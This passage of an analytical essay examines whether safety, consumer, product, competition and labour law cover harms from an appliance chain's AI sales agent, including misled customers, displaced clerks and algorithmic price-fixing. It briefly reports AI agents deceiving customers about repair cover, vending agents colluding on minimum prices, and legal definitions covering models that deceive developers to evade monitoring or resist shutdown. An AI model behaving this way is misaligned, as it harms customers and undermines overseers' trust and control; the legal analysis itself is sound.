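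Dismissals can't reach this threshold, however many shops copy the chain. In a year out of work, 20,000 clerks on $50,000 a year would lose $1 billion in wages, but a future wage isn't normally property, and the loss would come from many managers' decisions rather than a single incident. Losing a job can also lead to an earlier death. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in 2009 that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Even 50 such deaths wouldn't count, because a model that replaces clerks by answering complaints well hasn't attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control.

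The misled customers' losses come closer to counting, because the definition of theft includes theft by false pretense, which roughly means getting someone's property by deliberately lying to them. A human salesman who knowingly sold cover that didn't exist might be guilty of it. But the losses are far below the $1 billion threshold. The chain's agent cost 100,000 customers $350 each, or $35 million. If it had cheated all one million of the chain's customers by the same amount, the total would be $350 million. A shopping agent used by hundreds of chains could pass $1 billion, though its developer would argue that millions of separate sales aren't a single incident.

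The statute applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Before the complaints arrived, nobody at the chain was checking what the agent told customers. Once the managers had read the complaints and decided not to change the reward, a lawyer could argue that humans were overseeing the agent. The managers' decision therefore makes the statute less likely to apply, even though it makes them more blameworthy.

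The chain wouldn't answer to the state under these laws, which apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to such companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. If one of them built the model behind the agent, it could be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, reporting an incident late or breaking its own safety rules, but not for the harm itself. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly create no right for anyone else to sue.

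All three laws count it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not cover a model that lies to a shopper about a dishwasher.

### Broader words in Europe

The EU AI Act calls the appliance chain a "deployer" and the company that built the agent a "provider". If the chain had the agent built and used it under its own name, it would be both. In the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

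- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or minimum sum. A lawyer could argue that $35 million in customers' losses is serious harm to property. Another could point out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects workers against unjustified dismissal. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, so both arguments are at least possible.

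Even a successful argument might not help, because only providers of "high-risk" systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. The high-risk list includes software that decides whom to hire or dismiss, but not an ordinary AI sales agent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

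The EU AI Act comes closest to covering job displacement in its definition of "systemic risk". The term means risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". One chain's dismissals wouldn't qualify, but mass unemployment caused by a few widely used models might. *Recital 110* supports that reading by mentioning effects on "economic security", though recitals only help interpret the law and create no duties.

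Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they are managing systemic risks. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Displacement isn't one of the four. But ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says providers must also look for other risks, including risks to societal well-being, so a provider could put displacement on its own list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits the safety chapter to providers of models, so the chapter doesn't cover a shop that only uses a model.

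The Act's ban on manipulation is more likely to apply to the chain. Article 5 forbids companies from selling or using AI systems that distort people's decisions through deceptive techniques in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company doesn't intend the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The dispute would be over whether losing $350 is significant harm. It might be for a customer who then can't pay for a repair, but it probably isn't for most customers.

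### The misled customer's claim

Ordinary consumer law is much easier for the customers to use. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects her choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive her. Most states have similar laws, and many of them let customers sue for themselves. EU law also bans misleading commercial practices.

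The operator of a chatbot can be liable for false claims it makes to customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. He had to show that the information was false, that he had relied on it and that the airline had been careless, but he didn't have to show why the chatbot made the error.

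A customer therefore doesn't have to prove whether the agent was indifferent or mistaken. She can show that its claim was false with a copy of the conversation and the terms of her repair plan. The managers' state of mind matters more, because courts often impose heavier penalties on a company that knew about the false claims. In New Mexico, for example, a willful breach of the consumer law can cost up to $5,000 per violation. If a court imposed the maximum for each of the 100,000 misled customers, the chain would owe $500 million, five times what it gains from the agent in a year.

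Most customers would never bring a claim, though. Someone who has lost $350 may not know it until her machine breaks, and by then she may not remember what the agent promised. American terms of sale also often require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which is rarely worth the trouble for that amount. A public enforcer can act for all of them, but only if it finds out about the problem.

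A new federal AI law probably wouldn't take away this protection. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no federal statute yet overrides state AI laws. Its article *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. The bill would leave in place generally applicable law and rules for companies that use AI, including a shop's liability for lying to its customers.

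### When the design itself causes harm

Product liability makes companies pay when their products injure people or damage other property. It often excludes purely financial losses, so it is usually a poor fit for the misled customers. It would fit better if the agent told someone that a recalled gas cooker was safe and the cooker then exploded.

Recent social media cases have tested how far this kind of liability extends to software that makes money by holding people's attention. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her mental health as a child. She blamed features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, not particular posts. The focus on design was important because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation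 and another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought under its consumer law over children's safety. Meta and Google said they would appeal. A verdict on one woman's history doesn't establish that these features injure users in general, and higher courts may disagree with the legal theory. But the Los Angeles case shows that a company can be held responsible for a profitable design even when the software did what the company wanted.

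The same theory would help an appliance customer only if the agent's design had injured her. Causation would be harder to prove than the injury itself. A teenager may be unhappy for many reasons besides Instagram, and her lawyers have to persuade a jury that its design was a substantial cause.

A revised EU directive will give European claimants a clearer route to compensation. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. Courts can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove one. But doing a clerk's job well would not make the agent defective, even if she became depressed after losing her job.

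### Prices without a meeting

Liability under competition law depends heavily on how the prices came about. In the United States, competitors break the law when they *agree* to fix prices. The operators of the Q-learning programs that learned to set high prices without communicating would probably not be liable, because there may be no agreement to punish.

By contrast, if real shops had used the vending agents that wrote to each other proposing a minimum price, the messages would be evidence of an agreement. A shopkeeper couldn't safely defend himself by saying that his software made it. In the US, buyers who prove a price-fixing agreement can claim three times their losses, and courts can fine companies and imprison individuals. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

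Some cases fall between the two, such as competing landlords who use the same company's software to recommend rents. The US Justice Department sued one such company, RealPage, in 2024. A settlement proposed the following year would limit RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data. California has since changed its law to address shared pricing algorithms specifically, but the law still requires an agreement or pressure on someone to adopt a price. A shop whose agent independently learns to charge more would be hard to hold liable under either approach.

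### What an employer owes the clerks

The chain's clerks would have few claims in most of the United States, where an employer can dismiss people for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. Federal law does require large employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If all 1,200 clerks worked at one call centre and the chain gave them no notice, each could claim up to 60 days' pay. At $50,000 a year, that is about $8,200 each, or just under $10 million in total. After paying that, the chain would owe them nothing more.

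Notice gives a clerk time to look for another job but no say in the decision. EU law goes further by requiring employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, with a view to reaching an agreement. The representatives can ask for retraining, fewer dismissals or better severance pay, though the employer can usually go ahead if the talks fail.

Some proposals instead aim to keep a human involved in firing decisions. In 2026, California legislators considered a rule against letting software alone decide whom to fire. Such a rule would protect a driver whose app dismissed him by mistake. It wouldn't help Rosa, because her managers decided to replace her and would have signed the dismissal letters themselves.

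Chinese labour law has given some displaced workers more. It lets an employer end a contract, with notice and severance pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, arbitrators decided that replacing a map-data worker with AI didn't qualify, because automation was the company's own choice. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result for a man dismissed after he refused a lower-paid post. An employer generally owes twice the normal severance for an unlawful dismissal, or roughly two months' pay for each year of service. A clerk earning $50,000 a year with ten years' service would get about $83,000 under that formula.

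These decisions treat automation as a risk that the employer chose and should therefore help pay for, but they leave the worker with money instead of a job. They don't forbid automation, and an employer that offers a reasonable transfer may satisfy the law.

### Whether displacement is a safety matter

People who want safety law to cover displacement can point out that compensation comes only after the harm. A regulator could stop a harmful system before it was released. The EU Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have a similar power. Their draft would also create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,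 2026) reports that a group of business leaders has asked for the government to have authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that displacement could leave people too weak to make a government tax the machines. Acting early would matter most in that case, because people might lose that power before it was clear whether the losses were serious.

Existing state laws offer little support for this argument because they cannot block a release over its effects on jobs. Their penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that amount.

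The more basic problem is that even a regulator with stronger powers would have to predict job losses before a model went on sale. Economists can't agree even on how much of the recent fall in junior hiring was due to AI. Nobody can inspect a general-purpose model and tell how many shops will use it to dismiss clerks and how many will use it to serve more customers. By contrast, a laboratory can test whether a model will help someone make a bioweapon.

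*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) favours an international guide for settings where protecting life and physical integrity comes first. It defines risk mitigation as making harm less likely or less severe, and excludes measures that only transfer the risk. Under that definition, paying a clerk after her dismissal is closer to insurance than to mitigation, though it may be exactly what she needs.

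Lawmakers can also adjust a tax or a benefit to losses that differ from person to person. The clerk who hated her job needs an income, a younger one may need training, and a town that has lost its main employer may need investment. Blocking the model would treat them all alike and keep hospitals from using it. Choosing between these options means deciding who should pay for whom, which is a reason to leave the choice to officials voters can remove.

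Elected bodies can be slow, or can give in to companies that spend heavily on lobbying. But they can also act before the dismissals begin, by requiring longer notice, taxing automation or paying for retraining. They may also have a reason to hurry. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

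At a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia suggested that states keep authority over matters such as fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, an industry representative, worried more about companies facing different rules in every state. Fiefia's proposal suits the misled customers well, because state enforcers already deal with fraud. Job displacement fits neither category, and a state that acted alone in taxing automation heavily might lose the business to its neighbour.

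Tax, labour and welfare law are better suited than safety law to dealing with lost jobs and income. The case for involving safety regulators is stronger when displacement threatens people's ability to correct the AI systems that replaced them. For example, if a country handed its payments, power grid and courts to AI that nobody could switch off, unemployment benefit would not restore human control.

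Even here, the usual definitions of loss of control may not help. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who compared such definitions, quote one from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Most of it concerns systems that disobey instructions, exceed their intended scope or resist shutdown. It would mostly not cover a thousand obedient agents that each took over work their owners wanted to hand over. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their own analysis because it is so uncertain. As a modest start, providers could report what their largest customers use models to automate, so that legislatures have better evidence than forecasts.

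### Losses without a defendant

No law examined here requires a sales agent to give customers' welfare any weight. If it tells the truth, honours its contracts and reaches no agreement with competitors, it can recommend whichever suitable-looking machine earns the chain the most, even if a cheaper one would serve the customer better. Human shop assistants are allowed to do the same. But some professionals, such as lawyers and trustees, must put a client's interests first, and a legislature could extend that duty to AI agents that claim to act for a shopper.

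Buyers may also have nobody to sue when they pay more because pricing agents have independently learned not to compete. Adults who use an app only because everyone else uses it have nobody to sue either, unless they can show that its design injured them or that the company deceived them.

Workers abroad have even fewer options. If an American company replaces a call center contractor in Manila with an AI agent, the contractor's former call handlers may have claims against the contractor under Philippine law, but they usually have none against the American company or the agent's developer.

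Young people whom firms never hire have the hardest loss to bring to court. A beginner whom the chain would have hired in an ordinary year has no contract with it, so she can't claim notice or severance pay, or challenge a dismissal.
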